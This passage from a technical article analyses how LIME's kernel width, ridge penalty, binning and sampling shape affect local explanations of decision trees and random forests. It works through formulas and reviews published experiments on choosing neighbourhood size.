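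The bound is very loose. It requires about 5 million samples for ten features with s = 1, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05, C = 1 and an x at a distance of √10. For a single step at D = 1, the standard errors imply that 8,000 samples are enough for a typical error of 0.01 across all ten weights. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports a larger gap for its own method, which fits five coefficients: its guarantee requires about 10¹¹ samples on a data set where 10³ suffice in practice. An estimate can also be within ε of the true weight and still miss a border. At D/s = 4 and s = 1, the true weight is 0.00013, so an estimate of zero is well within 0.01 of it.

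Agarwal and colleagues found that they needed fewer samples when s was smaller, although the bound suggests the opposite. Their models were smooth neural networks. A smooth function is closer to linear over a smaller neighbourhood, so η shrinks quickly as s decreases, and the standard error falls in proportion to s. For a point on a tree's border, η does not shrink, so the standard error grows as 1/s.

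### The ceiling on R-squared

The difference between differentiable functions and steps also affects fidelity. OptiLIME uses Taylor's theorem to predict that a linear model will fit better as the kernel narrows, but the theorem requires a differentiable function. For a step, narrowing the neighbourhood makes the fit worse or leaves it unchanged.

Write t for D/s. The fitted line has a variance of w²s² = φ(t)² over the samples. The output is 1 with probability Φ(−t) and 0 otherwise, so its variance is Φ(t)Φ(−t). Hence

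R² = φ(t)² / (Φ(t) · Φ(−t))

To see that this never exceeds 2/π, let m be the probability that a standard normal number lies between −t and t. Then Φ(t)Φ(−t) = (1 − m²)/4 and φ(t)² = e^(−t²)/(2π), which gives

R² = (2/π) · e^(−t²) / (1 − m²)

It remains to show that m² is at most 1 − e^(−t²). If two independent standard normal numbers are the coordinates of a point in the plane, m² is the probability that the point lands in the square with sides of 2t centred at the origin. The probability that it lands in the circle through the square's corners is 1 − e^(−t²). The circle contains the square, so m² can't be larger than this.

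R² equals its ceiling of 0.64 at every s when x is exactly on the border. For any other x, R² approaches 0.64 only as s grows well beyond the value at which the weight peaks. An analyst who picks the s with the highest R² for a one-step classifier would therefore keep widening the neighbourhood indefinitely. An R² of 0.5 is not evidence of a bad fit for such a classifier, because no line could do much better. Staircases can exceed 0.64, because a line follows many small steps closely.

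### Two causes of all-zero weights

Sometimes every weight is exactly zero or rounds to zero when displayed. This can happen for two quite different reasons.

One reason a weight can be zero is that no sample crossed a border, so all the outputs are identical. This zero shows that the classifier's output is constant across the samples, but it doesn't indicate how far away the nearest border is.

The kernel can also be so narrow that almost all the importance falls on the explained point, x, itself. This can happen with any model, even a linear one. Suppose the data have twenty standardised features, the 5,000 samples are centred on x with a standard deviation of 1, and the kernel narrows s to 0.5. The average importance of a sample is then 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so the 5,000 samples have a combined importance of about 0.005. The software also includes x among the samples, with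 an importance of 1. The combined importance of the other samples shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. With ten features, the same kernel would leave it at about 5.

The kernel and the ridge penalty together produce the zeros. Without the penalty, least squares on twenty-one or more samples in general position recovers a linear function of twenty features exactly, however small the importances. The penalty multiplies a linear model's slope along a feature by S/(S + λ), where S is the importance-weighted sum of squared distances along that feature. In the twenty-feature example, S averages about 0.0012, so the default λ of 1 reduces a slope of 1 to a weight of about 0.001.

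Garreau and von Luxburg state that the weights of default tabular LIME approach zero as the kernel width does. Their formula omits the penalty, and for linear models it gives weights that do not depend on the kernel width, so the statement can be true in general only if the penalty is included. At ordinary widths the penalty hardly matters. When they explained a linear model with 5,000 samples, a penalty of λ = 1 gave the same results as no penalty, and the weights visibly shrank only at λ = 1,000.

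*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces LIME's instability on images to the same interplay. Each feature records whether one segment of the picture is present, and LIME removes each segment with probability one half. With twenty segments and the paper's kernel width of 0.25, an image missing half of them has an importance of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and an image missing just one has about 10⁻⁷. The paper's new version builds the kernel into the sampling, so it keeps each segment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and counts all samples equally. Its weights converge to the same limit as LIME's. The number of samples required in the paper's analysis contains a factor of 2^(8d) for LIME, where d is the number of segments, and d⁵ for the new version.

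This works well at a kernel width of 0.5, where about 1,500 of 5,000 images would lack at least one segment. But at 0.25, the probability of removing a given segment is about one in nine million, and the expected number of removed segments across all 5,000 images is about 0.01. Because the features are either on or off, the closest other images to the explained image are those missing one segment, so a narrow enough neighbourhood contains only the explained image.

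*s-LIME* avoids this by partly fading out segments and by drawing numerical features from a narrow normal distribution around x, again giving every sample equal importance. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the surrogate's weights approach the model's gradient if the model is smooth. For a random forest they become zero, because the samples no longer reach a border. The paper calls such weights mathematically consistent but useless, and suggests a larger neighbourhood or a rule-based explanation.

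The analyst can identify the cause from the classifier's raw outputs on the samples. If the outputs are all the same, the analyst should spread the samples further. If they differ, the analyst should check how much of the total importance belongs to the explained point, and either widen the kernel or draw the samples closer to x.

### Samples with a different shape

For any sampling distribution centred on x with independent features, a jump J at a distance D above x contributes

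J · E[(z − x) · 1{z − x > D}] / Var(z)

to the weight of its feature, provided the jump does not depend on the other features. For normal samples this is J times the sampling density at the border. For uniform samples between x − r and x + r, it is

J · 3(r² − D²) / (4r³)

if D is less than r, and exactly zero otherwise. The contribution is a parabola in D, although the uniform density itself is flat. This is because least squares gives more influence to samples farther from the centre, and a border near the edge has few samples beyond it.

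Laplace samples have a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal ones. For a jump of 1 at a distance of 1, the three shapes compare as follows when they have the same standard deviation:

| Standard deviation | Uniform | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.000007 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.242 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.176 | 0.149 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.068 |

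In large neighbourhoods, the shape changes the weight by about a quarter. In small ones, whether the weight is nonzero depends on the distribution's tails. The uniform distribution has a sharp cutoff, so the analyst can state exactly how far away a border can be and still affect the weight. It also has a higher ceiling on R², and for a single step its R² is 0.75 · (1 − D²/r²).

The centre of the samples also affects the weights. By default, LIME centres its samples on the training mean. If the samples are normal and binning is off, multiplying the sampling and kernel bell curves gives another bell curve, centred a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of the way from the mean to x. At the default kernel width, that fraction is 31% for four features and 8% for twenty. With twenty features, the weights therefore describe the classifier near the average training example, and two very different applicants would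 get nearly the same explanation.

### Weight on a feature the classifier ignores

If the features vary independently in the samples, a feature that the classifier never uses has zero covariance with the output, so its weight is zero apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg prove the same result for the default binned version, which also samples each feature independently.

Dependence between the features can break this. Let x₁ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, let x₂ = x₁², and let the classifier return 1 only when x₁ = 1. It never looks at x₂. Yet on all three possible inputs its output equals

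0.5 · x₁ + 0.5 · x₂

so the surrogate fits perfectly, with an R² of 1, and gives the unused feature as much weight as the used one. The two features have a correlation of zero, so checking for correlations would not reveal the problem. Versions of LIME that use the original data as samples are exposed to it, because real features often have curved relationships.

With correlated normal samples, a feature that the classifier ignores still gets zero weight, as long as the correlation is not perfect. The weights are still the gradient of the blurred classifier, and moving the centre of the samples along an ignored feature x₂ doesn't change the average output, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

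This also follows from the regression. For normal samples, the best prediction of an unused feature from the used ones is linear. The surrogate already contains the used features as linear terms, so the unused feature adds nothing that helps predict the output, and its weight is zero. In the three-point example, the best prediction of x₂ is x₁², so the surrogate uses x₂ as a substitute for x₁², which it can't represent with a linear term in x₁.

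The ridge penalty weakens this protection because it spreads weight across correlated features. With a correlation of 0.9, unit variances and a penalty of 0.1 per sample, the used feature keeps 72% of its unpenalised weight and the unused feature gets 23% of that weight. The default penalty of 1, spread over 5,000 fully weighted samples, is 500 times smaller and has almost no effect, but a narrow kernel can make it matter by reducing the samples' weights.

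Amoukou and Brunel set a stricter standard and argue that LIME fails even with independent features, because it gives weight to features that matter only elsewhere in the input space. Their test model uses x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is negative, and x₃ and x₄ when x₆ is positive. If x has x₆ = −1, the samples are normal with s = 1, and x₄ has a coefficient of 5, then LIME gives x₄ a weight of 5 · Φ(−1), or about 0.8, although x₄ has no effect when x₆ is negative. They are right about this, but their own illustration is less convincing. It shows non-zero weights for x₁ and x₃, which should be only noise with independent samples, because both features have coefficients of zero everywhere in the model.

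A standard that counts only effects inside the explained point's own region is not useful for a piecewise-constant classifier. No feature has an effect there, so a method that met the standard would return zero for every feature, as the gradient does.

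## Theory: what the default tabular LIME computes on a decision tree

The formulas so far describe a linear fit to normally distributed numerical features. By default, LIME's tabular software first replaces each value with a yes/no indicator of whether it falls in the same range as the explained point's value. The weights therefore compare that range with the rest of the data rather than measuring a slope. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the values these weights converge to, which for a tree are explicit sums over its leaves.

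### From numbers to bins

With d features and p bins per feature, their description of the procedure comes down to five steps:

1. Cut each feature into p bins at the quantiles of the training data. The default is p = 4, so each bin holds about a quarter of the values.
2. For each sample and each feature separately, pick a bin at random with equal probability. Then draw a value inside it from a normal distribution truncated to the bin, using the mean and standard deviation of the training values there.
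3. Run the classifier on the drawn values, but keep only d yes/no answers for the fit: mⱼ = 1 if the sample's value of feature j is in the same bin as the explained point's, and 0 if not.
4. Give the sample an importance of π = exp(−k / (2σ²)), where k is the number of features on which the bins differ and σ is the kernel width.
5. Fit the linear model to m₁, …, m_d.

The user then sees a weight next to a range, such as "7 < debt ≤ 12", instead of next to a feature.

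The source code in *lime tabular* follows step 2 except that it samples each bin in proportion to its frequency in the training data. For quartile bins, these frequencies are nearly equal unless many rows share the same value.

The explained point does not affect where these samples fall, only which of them count as matches. The software's option to centre the samples on the explained point has no effect while binning is on, because the code uses it only when binning is off. Binning also makes distance much less meaningful. If 12 is the highest quartile boundary, debts of 12.1 and 300 are equally far from a debt of 11.9.

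### A difference between two averages

Write q = exp(−1/(2σ²)) for the factor by which each mismatched bin reduces a sample's importance, and c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · q for the average of this factor over the bins of one feature. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for any bounded model f and without a ridge penalty, the weight of feature j converges to

wⱼ = c⁻ᵈ · { p²c²/(pc − 1) · E[π mⱼ f(z)] − pc/(pc − 1) · E[π f(z)] }

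as the number of samples grows. The explained point has to lie within the range of the training data.

The formula is simpler than it looks. The importance π is a product of one factor per feature, so the features stay independent after weighting, and the weight of feature j is again a covariance divided by a variance, Cov(mⱼ, f) / Var(mⱼ). For a yes/no variable, that ratio is the difference between two group averages:

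wⱼ = (average output of samples in the explained point's bin on feature j) − (average output of all other samples)

Both averages use the importances π. This version also holds when the bins have unequal frequencies.

With a very wide kernel, every sample counts equally and the formula becomes

wⱼ = p/(p − 1) · (E[f(z) | same bin on feature j] − E[f(z)])

which is the model's mean in the shared bin minus its overall mean, multiplied by 4/3 for quartiles. Nothing in this limit is local except the choice of bin.

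Garreau and von Luxburg report that every weight tends to zero as the kernel becomes very narrow. As the previous section explained, this holds only with the ridge penalty. Without the penalty, the formula for feature j's weight tends to the model's average in the explained point's own cell (the box formed by its bins on all d features) minus its average over the p − 1 cells that differ on feature j alone. This would be a sensible local comparison, but the penalty prevents the software from computing it.

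The theorem also states how many samples are sufficient, but this bound is even looser than that of Agarwal and colleagues. For two features, four bins, outputs between −1 and 1, and an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability, it is about 10¹⁸ samples. In the example below, the default 5,000 samples already give a standard error of about 0.01 on a weight of 0.34.

### Which kernel width is the default

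Published accounts disagree on the default kernel width σ. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75d), while their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, gives 0.75d, possibly meaning the squared width. LIME's source code and documentation both give σ = 0.75√d, so the squared width is 0.5625d rather than 0.75d. For two features, it is 1.125 rather than 1.5.

Under the true default, a sample that differs from the explained point on k of d features has weight exp(−k/(1.125d)). A sample that differs on every feature still has weight exp(−0.889), which is 41% of the weight of a perfect match, for any d. The default kernel therefore does little to make the explanation local.

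Other software can change the default kernel width without the user noticing. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the same explainer, sets the width to 25 regardless of the number of features. At that width, each mismatch reduces a sample's weight by less than 0.1%, so for ordinary tabular data the weights are nearly the same as in the wide-kernel limit.

### One rectangle

A tree is a sum of indicator functions of rectangles, so one rectangle is the natural place to start. Let A be a rectangle inside a single cell of LIME's grid, and let the model return 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. Garreau and von Luxburg's result uses two quantities:

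- The relative importance I(A) is the probability that a sample drawn from A's cell lands in A. It is 1 if A fills the cell, and roughly A's share of the cell's volume otherwise. It has nothing to do with the importance π of a sample.
- The bin distance D(x, A) is the number of features on which the explained point x is in a different bin from A.

If x shares A's bin on feature j, the weight is

wⱼ = I(A) · q^D(x, A) / (pc)ᵈ⁻¹

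and if it does not, the weight is

wⱼ = −I(A) · q^(D(x, A) − 1) / ((p − 1)(pc)ᵈ⁻¹)

Take two features with four bins each, a squared kernel width of 1.5, and a rectangle that fills one cell. Then q = 0.717, c = 0.787 and pc = 3.15. A point in the cell gets 1/3.15, or 0.318, on both features. A point that shares only the first feature's bin gets 0.318 · 0.717 = 0.227 on that feature and −0.318/3 = −0.106 on the other. A point that shares neither gets −0.106 · 0.717 = −0.076 on both. Repeating the calculation for other kernel widths gives:

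| Squared kernel width | In the cell: both weights | Shares only feature 1's bin: weight 1 | Shares only feature 1's bin: weight 2 | Shares neither: both weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0, no penalty | 1 | 0 | −0.333 | 0 |
| 1.125 (software default) | 0.342 | 0.219 | −0.114 | −0.073 |
| 1.5 | 0.318 | 0.227 | −0.106 | −0.076 |
| Unlimited | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.083 | −0.083 |

The weight of 0.219 on feature 1 is hard to justify. The model returns 0 at the point being explained, and changing feature 1 alone cannot alter this because feature 2 is in the wrong bin. The whole weight comes from samples in which feature 2 has also moved. The weight of −0.114 on feature 2 is easier to defend, since moving feature 2 into the right bin would raise the output to 1.

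R-squared gives some indication of how poorly the surrogate fits. At the default kernel width, it is 0.51 for a point in the cell, 0.20 for a point that shares one bin with it, and 0.05 for a point that shares neither bin. At these points the surrogate predicts 0.57, 0.14 and −0.05, while the model returns 1, 0 and 0.

### A whole tree

The leaves of a real tree rarely fit inside LIME's cells, so Garreau and von Luxburg first cut each leaf along the grid into pieces that do. Adding up the results for the pieces, each multiplied by the tree's value f(A), gives

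wⱼ = (pc)⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ · { Σ f(A) I(A) q^D(x, A) − 1/(p − 1) · Σ f(A) I(A) q^(D(x, A) − 1) }

The left sum runs over the pieces that share x's bin on feature j, and the right sum over the rest. The same formula applies to a random forest, with the forest's regions in place of the tree's leaves.

Within one cell, the values f(A) I(A) add up to the tree's average over that cell. The weights depend on the tree only through these cell averages, so any structure finer than a bin disappears. For the loan tree, suppose that the quartile boundaries are at 20, 35 and 50 for income and at 3, 7 and 12 for debt, and that samples spread evenly within each bin. The cell averages are then:

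| Income | Debt up to 3 | Debt 3 to 7 | Debt 7 to 12 | Debt over 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 to 35 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 35 to 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Over 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 8 gets a weight of 0.29 for income and −0.02 for debt at the default kernel width. Yet this applicant is two thousand away from a debt threshold where the predicted probability drops from 0.9 to 0.4. That threshold is inside the bin from 7 to 12, so the bin mixes good and bad outcomes and its average is close to those of the other debt bins. In the Gaussian calculation for the same applicant, the weight per thousand was six times as large for debt as for income.

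The result also depends on the quartiles of the training data. If the debt boundaries were at 3, 6 and 10 instead, the bin from 6 to 10 would contain only debts on the good side of the threshold, and the weight for debt would be 0.11, even with the same tree, applicant and kernel width.

Garreau and von Luxburg checked the tree formula against the software. They trained two trees of depth 3 on uniform data between −10 and 10, one to predict the sum of the features and the other the sum of their squares. They then ran LIME 100 times on each tree and compared its weights with those the formula gives for the fitted tree's partition. The formula predicted the weights accurately for both trees.

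### The alignment artefact

The weight of 0.219 in the rectangle example is what Garreau and von Luxburg call an artefact. A feature can get a large weight at a point where the model is flat, if the point lines up with a distant rectangle along that feature. The rectangle's distance doesn't matter, because the bin distance counts mismatched features and ignores how far apart the bins are.

They demonstrate this with a tree trained on a single bump in two dimensions. For a point near the bump, LIME gives large weights, as it should. For two other points in line with the bump, the weight of the first feature stays high even though both points are far from the bump.

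They consider this behaviour undesirable but expect it to be less visible in high dimension, where such alignments are less common. They also suspect that local variation dominates in complicated models. I think the argument about dimension holds only for rectangles with limits on nearly every feature. If a rectangle occupies one cell of a ten-feature grid, a point inside it gets weights of only about 0.000007, which makes both the artefact and the genuine effect invisible.

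Most leaves of a shallow tree restrict only a few features. For these leaves, the artefact grows with the number of features in the data, because the default kernel widens as features are added. If the data set in the two-feature rectangle example had twenty features, eighteen of them unused, a point in the rectangle would get a coefficient of 0.258 on feature 1, and a point that shares only feature 1's bin would get 0.247. This coefficient barely distinguishes a point inside the rectangle from one that may be far outside it.

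Garreau and von Luxburg suggest a distance that depends on more than the yes/no answers. Their earlier paper used one, the ordinary Euclidean distance between the sample and the explained point, but with that distance the kernel width can change the explanation of a linear model. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, a width of 1 gave weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, and a width of 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation. With the default distance, the kernel width has no effect on the weights for a linear model.

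### Thresholds and slopes after binning

The last point also holds for nonlinear models whose output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature, such as boosted trees with a single split each (before any conversion to a probability). The other features contribute the same amount on average whether or not feature j matches, so their contributions cancel. This leaves feature j's mean contribution in the explained point's bin minus the unweighted average of its mean contributions in the other bins. The kernel width does not affect this difference because all the mismatched bins of a feature carry the same factor q.

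If a classifier returns 1 when a single feature is above its training median and 0 otherwise, the feature's weight is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 at every point above the median and −0.67 at every point below, whatever the kernel width or the distance from the median. With Gaussian samples, a weight that stays stable as the neighbourhood is repeatedly doubled suggests a slope. This test is useless with the default settings because a single large step also produces a stable weight. When a binned weight does change with the kernel width, apart from sampling noise and the effect of the penalty, the features must interact.

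The example also shows that the sign of a weight doesn't give the direction of the feature's effect. Half of all points get a negative weight even though the classifier's output never falls as the feature rises. A negative weight means that the outputs in the explained point's bin are lower than elsewhere.

The same is true for a forest whose many small steps approximate a steady slope. If its output rises by 0.01 per unit on data spread evenly between −10 and 10, the four bins get weights of −0.10, −0.03, 0.03 and 0.10. With five bins, the middle one gets zero, because its average equals the average of the other four. Garreau and von Luxburg show this cancellation for a linear model with ten features. For a point near the centre of the data, going from four bins to five set all ten weights close to zero, whatever the model's coefficients.

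Apart from sampling noise, the explanation is the same everywhere within a cell. An applicant with a debt of 11 gets the same weights as the one with a debt of 8, although the tree gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The surrogate also makes the same prediction for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. Garreau and von Luxburg count this constancy as a kind of stability, since most small changes to the input leave the bins unchanged. But the explanation changes abruptly when a value crosses a bin boundary, even if the tree has no split there. More bins make the cells smaller, and turning binning off removes the cells.

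### Sums of trees and unused features

After binning, a forest's weights are still the average of its trees' weights. This holds even with the ridge penalty if LIME explains every tree on the same samples, because the fitted coefficients are still linear in the outputs. It can fail if LIME selects a subset of features before the fit, since different trees can lead to different selections.

Small changes to the model's output also change the weights only slightly. Each weight is a difference between two averages, so if retraining changes a forest's output by at most 0.01 at every input, no weight can move by more than 0.02. Garreau and von Luxburg prove a similar but looser bound for the whole vector of weights. If retraining slightly moves a split where the output jumps by a large amount, the output changes by the full jump on a thin strip of inputs, so neither bound is useful. The weights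 still change very little, because few samples land in the strip.

A feature that the tree doesn't use still gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on wine-quality data with a smooth kernel model that ignored the last six features, and the proof applies equally to trees. A feature that the model uses can also get a weight of zero, for example when the output rises steadily with the feature and the explained point is in the middle of five bins. A clearly non-zero weight shows that the tree uses the feature somewhere, but because of the alignment artefact, that can be in a region the explained point could reach only by changing other features too.

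## Experiments that vary the size of the neighbourhood

With binning turned off, the kernel width again controls the size of the neighbourhood to which the surrogate is fitted. In *s-LIME* (2022), Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues varied the width for a random forest trained on the small, public UCI wine data set. They explained the same wine at widths of 0.1, 0.75 and 100, keeping four features each time. At 0.1, LIME returned only zeros. It ranked the features differently at 0.75 than at 100.

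The zeros come from the kernel and the ridge penalty, not from the forest. The wine data have 13 features, so even with 5,000 standardised samples centred on the explained point, a width of 0.1 gives the samples a combined weight of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 1 for the explained point. At 0.75 their combined weight is only about 6.5, and they carry roughly as much information as 160 equally weighted samples. The paper shows one explanation per width, so some of the reordering between 0.75 and 100 may be sampling noise. It also gives 0.75 as LIME's default, but the default for the wine data is 2.7.

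Gaudel and colleagues instead propose a sampler that weights all samples equally and sets the neighbourhood's size only by how widely it spreads them. They prove that LIME is a special case of this scheme, since some sampling distribution always reproduces LIME's weighting. The sampler needs inputs that can vary continuously, so it doesn't work for text.

When the neighbourhood is very small, the linear surrogate still gives all-zero weights for trees and forests, so the paper recommends using a larger neighbourhood or a rule-based explanation for these models. For the same reason, the paper separates piecewise-constant models from the others when it compares fits.

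### A poor fit that names the right features

For each combination of data and classifier, Gaudel and colleagues chose the size with the highest average R-squared over the test points. Where they knew which features the classifier used, they also measured recall (the share of those features that the explanation names) and precision (the share of named features that the classifier uses). These are the results for two tabular data sets, Diabetes and Compas, the second of which concerns criminal reoffending:

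| Data and classifier | R², new sampler | R², LIME | Recall, new sampler | Precision, new sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes, decision tree | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.62 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Compas, logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compas, decision tree | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
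| Compas, random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | – |

The new sampler matches or beats LIME on the smooth models, sometimes by a lot, but makes almost no difference on the trees and forests.

For the Diabetes tree, the surrogate explains less than half of the variance but identifies 95% of the features that the tree uses. LIME has a similar recall of 0.94. If this is the usual Diabetes data set with eight features, choosing three at random would give a recall of about 0.38.

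R-squared and recall can come apart like this because they ask for different things. A high R-squared requires the line to reproduce the outputs, which no line can do for a large jump. Naming the right features only requires their weights to stand out from the noise on the unused ones. For independent features and N equally weighted samples, the size of a feature's weight in standard errors is roughly

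√( N · R²ⱼ / (1 − R²) )

where R²ⱼ is the part of R-squared that comes from feature j. With 5,000 samples and a total R-squared of 0.46, a feature that explains just 0.1% of the variance already has a weight three standard errors from zero. In the earlier two-feature example, where the classifier returns 1 only if x₁ exceeds 1 and x₂ exceeds 0, the fit explains 32% of the variance and the smaller of the two weights is about 15 standard errors from zero.

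A good recall score doesn't show that an explanation is local. On the Compas tree, LIME's precision is 0.33 with a standard deviation of zero, so a three-feature explanation always contains exactly one correct feature. R-squared doesn't vary between test points either. Both results would be expected if the chosen neighbourhood were so large that every point got practically the same surrogate. The one correct feature could then be the feature in the tree's first split, which is on every point's path. Recall would still look respectable, because for some points the tree uses no other feature.

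### R-squared as a guide to size

Gaudel and colleagues also report that R-squared helps to choose the neighbourhood size. On StarlightCurves, a data set of time series, they measured coverage, which is the share of the truly important stretches of a series that the explanation picks out. Coverage peaked at the sizes where R-squared peaked, both on average and for individual series. They call this a strong result for practitioners, who can compute R-squared without knowing which features the model uses.

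One of the models in that test, Fast Shapelets, is a decision tree for time series. At small neighbourhood sizes, the new sampler gave it all-zero weights, and LIME did better. At the best size for each method, the new sampler had a coverage of 0.68 and LIME had 0.45, although the new sampler's R-squared was only 0.25. A logistic regression on the same data had an R-squared of 0.99, about four times as high, but its coverage was 0.81, only 13 points higher.

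These results support using R-squared to compare neighbourhood sizes for one classifier, but not to compare classifiers. Even comparing sizes is a problem for trees, because when there is a single jump away from the explained point, the least local explanation has the highest R-squared. This seems to have happened on the Compas tree.

The best size can also vary between series for the same model. On a deep neural network, R-squared peaked at sizes of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three series. For the logistic regression, the same size was best for every series.

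Recent measurements on forests are close to those from 2022. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a median R-squared of 0.545 for LIME on a random forest, with 20.3% of explanations below 0.5. Binning the numerical features before generating the explanations changed the median by at most 0.002.

### Sweeping the width

Most of the tests so far compare a handful of sizes, but *LIME and Neighborhood*, a course-book chapter by Kopper from about 2020, covers whole ranges. Kopper trained a random forest on simulated data in which one feature has a wave-shaped effect and another is pure noise. At one point on a falling stretch of the wave, a kernel width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5, which matches the forest's local trend. A width of 2 gave an average slope of 0.64, which wrongly indicates that raising the feature near this point raises the prediction.

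At 0.08 the samples cross enough of the forest's small steps to recover the trend, while at 2 they cover several rises and falls.

Kopper then simulated a case with a known local answer. One feature had a true coefficient of 5 below a threshold and 0 above it, and the explained model was a regression spline (MARS), which can reproduce this pattern exactly. Neighbourhood widths between roughly 0.1 and 0.7 worked well. Below 0.1, the surrogate's weights varied greatly over 100 repetitions, and above 0.7 they moved towards the average slope over the whole range. Replacing MARS with a random forest gave qualitatively the same results.

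The known answer in this test is the slope in the process that generated the data. A forest trained on those data has no slope of its own, so the test shows which widths recover the trend the forest has learned. It can't show which width is right for explaining individual jumps in the forest's predictions. Users need to know about those jumps to tell whether a small change in the input would alter the prediction.

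The results were much less clear on real data. Kopper explained a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., limited each explanation to three features, and counted how often each feature appeared at widths from almost 0 to 20. One day had a fairly stable local explanation between widths of 0.5 and 1, consisting of temperature, wind speed and the weather situation. Several other days had no such range. Their selected features varied erratically at small widths, and once the selection settled, it was already the global one, which always included temperature and humidity. Kopper concedes that it is hard to tell why the days differ without a known correct explanation for comparison.

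Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, repeated this kind of sweep on forests of 200 trees. They measured the root-mean-square error between surrogate and forest on 50,000 fresh samples, drawn around the explained point with a spread equal to the kernel width. They also tested LEMON, a 2023 variant that fits a linear surrogate to samples drawn in the same way as the test samples. Average errors in the predicted probability were:

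| Kernel width | LIME, Wine | LEMON, Wine | LIME, Diabetes | LEMON, Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| 0.3 | 0.118 | 0.051 | 0.141 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.112 | 0.064 |
| 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
| LIME default (2.7 for Wine, 2.25 for Diabetes) | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.247 | 0.100 |
| 4.0 | 0.545 | 0.120 | 0.419 | 0.096 |

The errors at 0.1 in the table are small partly because a forest's output barely changes over such a short distance, so a flat surrogate with no information in its weights would also have a small error. At 4.0, LIME's error on the wine forest is larger than that of a surrogate that always predicts 0.5, which can never be off by more than 0.5.

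The likely reason is extrapolation. LIME's samples have a spread of about 1 on standardised features, and raising the kernel width well above 1 doesn't move them farther out. The test samples at a width of 4 do lie farther out, where LIME never queried the forest. LEMON avoids this mismatch, and its error levels off at about 0.12.

### The tests in *Regional Explanations*

Amoukou and Brunel (2026) ran three tests of LIME on different kinds of model. In their example of LIME giving weight to a locally unused variable, which may show only sampling noise, the model is a hand-written function, not a tree. The function is piecewise linear and switches from one pair of features to another when x₆ changes sign.

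Their larger test is more convincing. It uses similar functions with non-zero coefficients and checks whether LIME's top-ranked features are the ones that affect the output on the explained point's side of the border. The simplest function has five candidate features, excluding the switching variable x₆, and two of them are correct at any point. Over 50 runs, LIME's top two were correct 53% of the time, compared with 40% expected from guessing. A global importance measure, which ignores the explained point, scored 50%, while their own method, which groups points where the same features matter, scored 97%.

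The score largely reflects the default neighbourhood size. Amoukou and Brunel used the LIME package with its default settings. With six features and four bins each, each feature whose bin differs from the explained point's reduces a sample's weight by only 14%. Samples on the explained point's side of the x₆ border carry 52% of the total weight, and those on the other side carry 48%, so LIME could hardly have distinguished the two halves of the function. A narrower neighbourhood would give more weight to the explained point's side, but the experiment doesn't include one.

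In the third test, which used credit data, Amoukou and Brunel halved the kernel width, and 20% of the weights for a random forest changed sign. The data cover 1,000 German applicants with 20 features each, and the original width was the median distance between pairs of applicants.

Halving the width probably changed the neighbourhood only slightly. For twenty standardised features, the median distance is about 6.3, and half of that is about 3.2, close to LIME's default. If the samples have a spread of 1 around the explained point, this halving reduces the neighbourhood size s only from 0.99 to 0.95. A change of less than 4% shouldn't reverse many weights that were clearly different from zero.

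Noise is a more plausible cause. A weight that is pure noise has an even chance of changing sign between any two runs, so the 20% could arise if two fifths of the weights were pure noise. Two runs at the same width would have settled whether noise was the cause, but the paper doesn't report any. The 20% is still a problem for anyone who interprets the signs of LIME's weights on this forest, though it may have little to do with the width.

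### Choosing the size automatically

The best width differs from point to point, so several methods try to set it automatically. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, includes such methods as OptiLIME and one that adapts the kernel while training the surrogate.

*OptiLIME* (2020) asks the user for a target R-squared and looks for the largest kernel width that still reaches it, on the assumption that this width gives the most stable weights. The search maximises

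R²(width) while R² is at or below the target, and 2 · target − R²(width) above it

which peaks where R-squared equals the target. OptiLIME also drops the ridge penalty, on the grounds that a classifier's outputs contain no noise for the penalty to suppress.

The paper demonstrates the trade-off between fit and stability on a one-dimensional polynomial. For trees, it uses a gradient-boosted survival model trained on NHANES I, a US health survey with 14,407 people and 79 features. It presents explanations for two randomly chosen people, using a target of 0.9. One more year of age raises the predicted risk of death by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The search produced a wider kernel for the older person, so the two figures reflect different neighbourhood sizes as well as different ages. The younger person's explanation was also less stable.

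A boosted model can reach a target of 0.9 because its output adds up many small steps. A classifier with one large jump can't, because its R-squared can't exceed 0.64 with normal samples. Any increase in R-squared then improves the formula's value, and R-squared increases with the width, so the search ends at the widest kernel allowed, contrary to the method's purpose. An analyst can easily spot this because the final explanation's R-squared will be well below the target.

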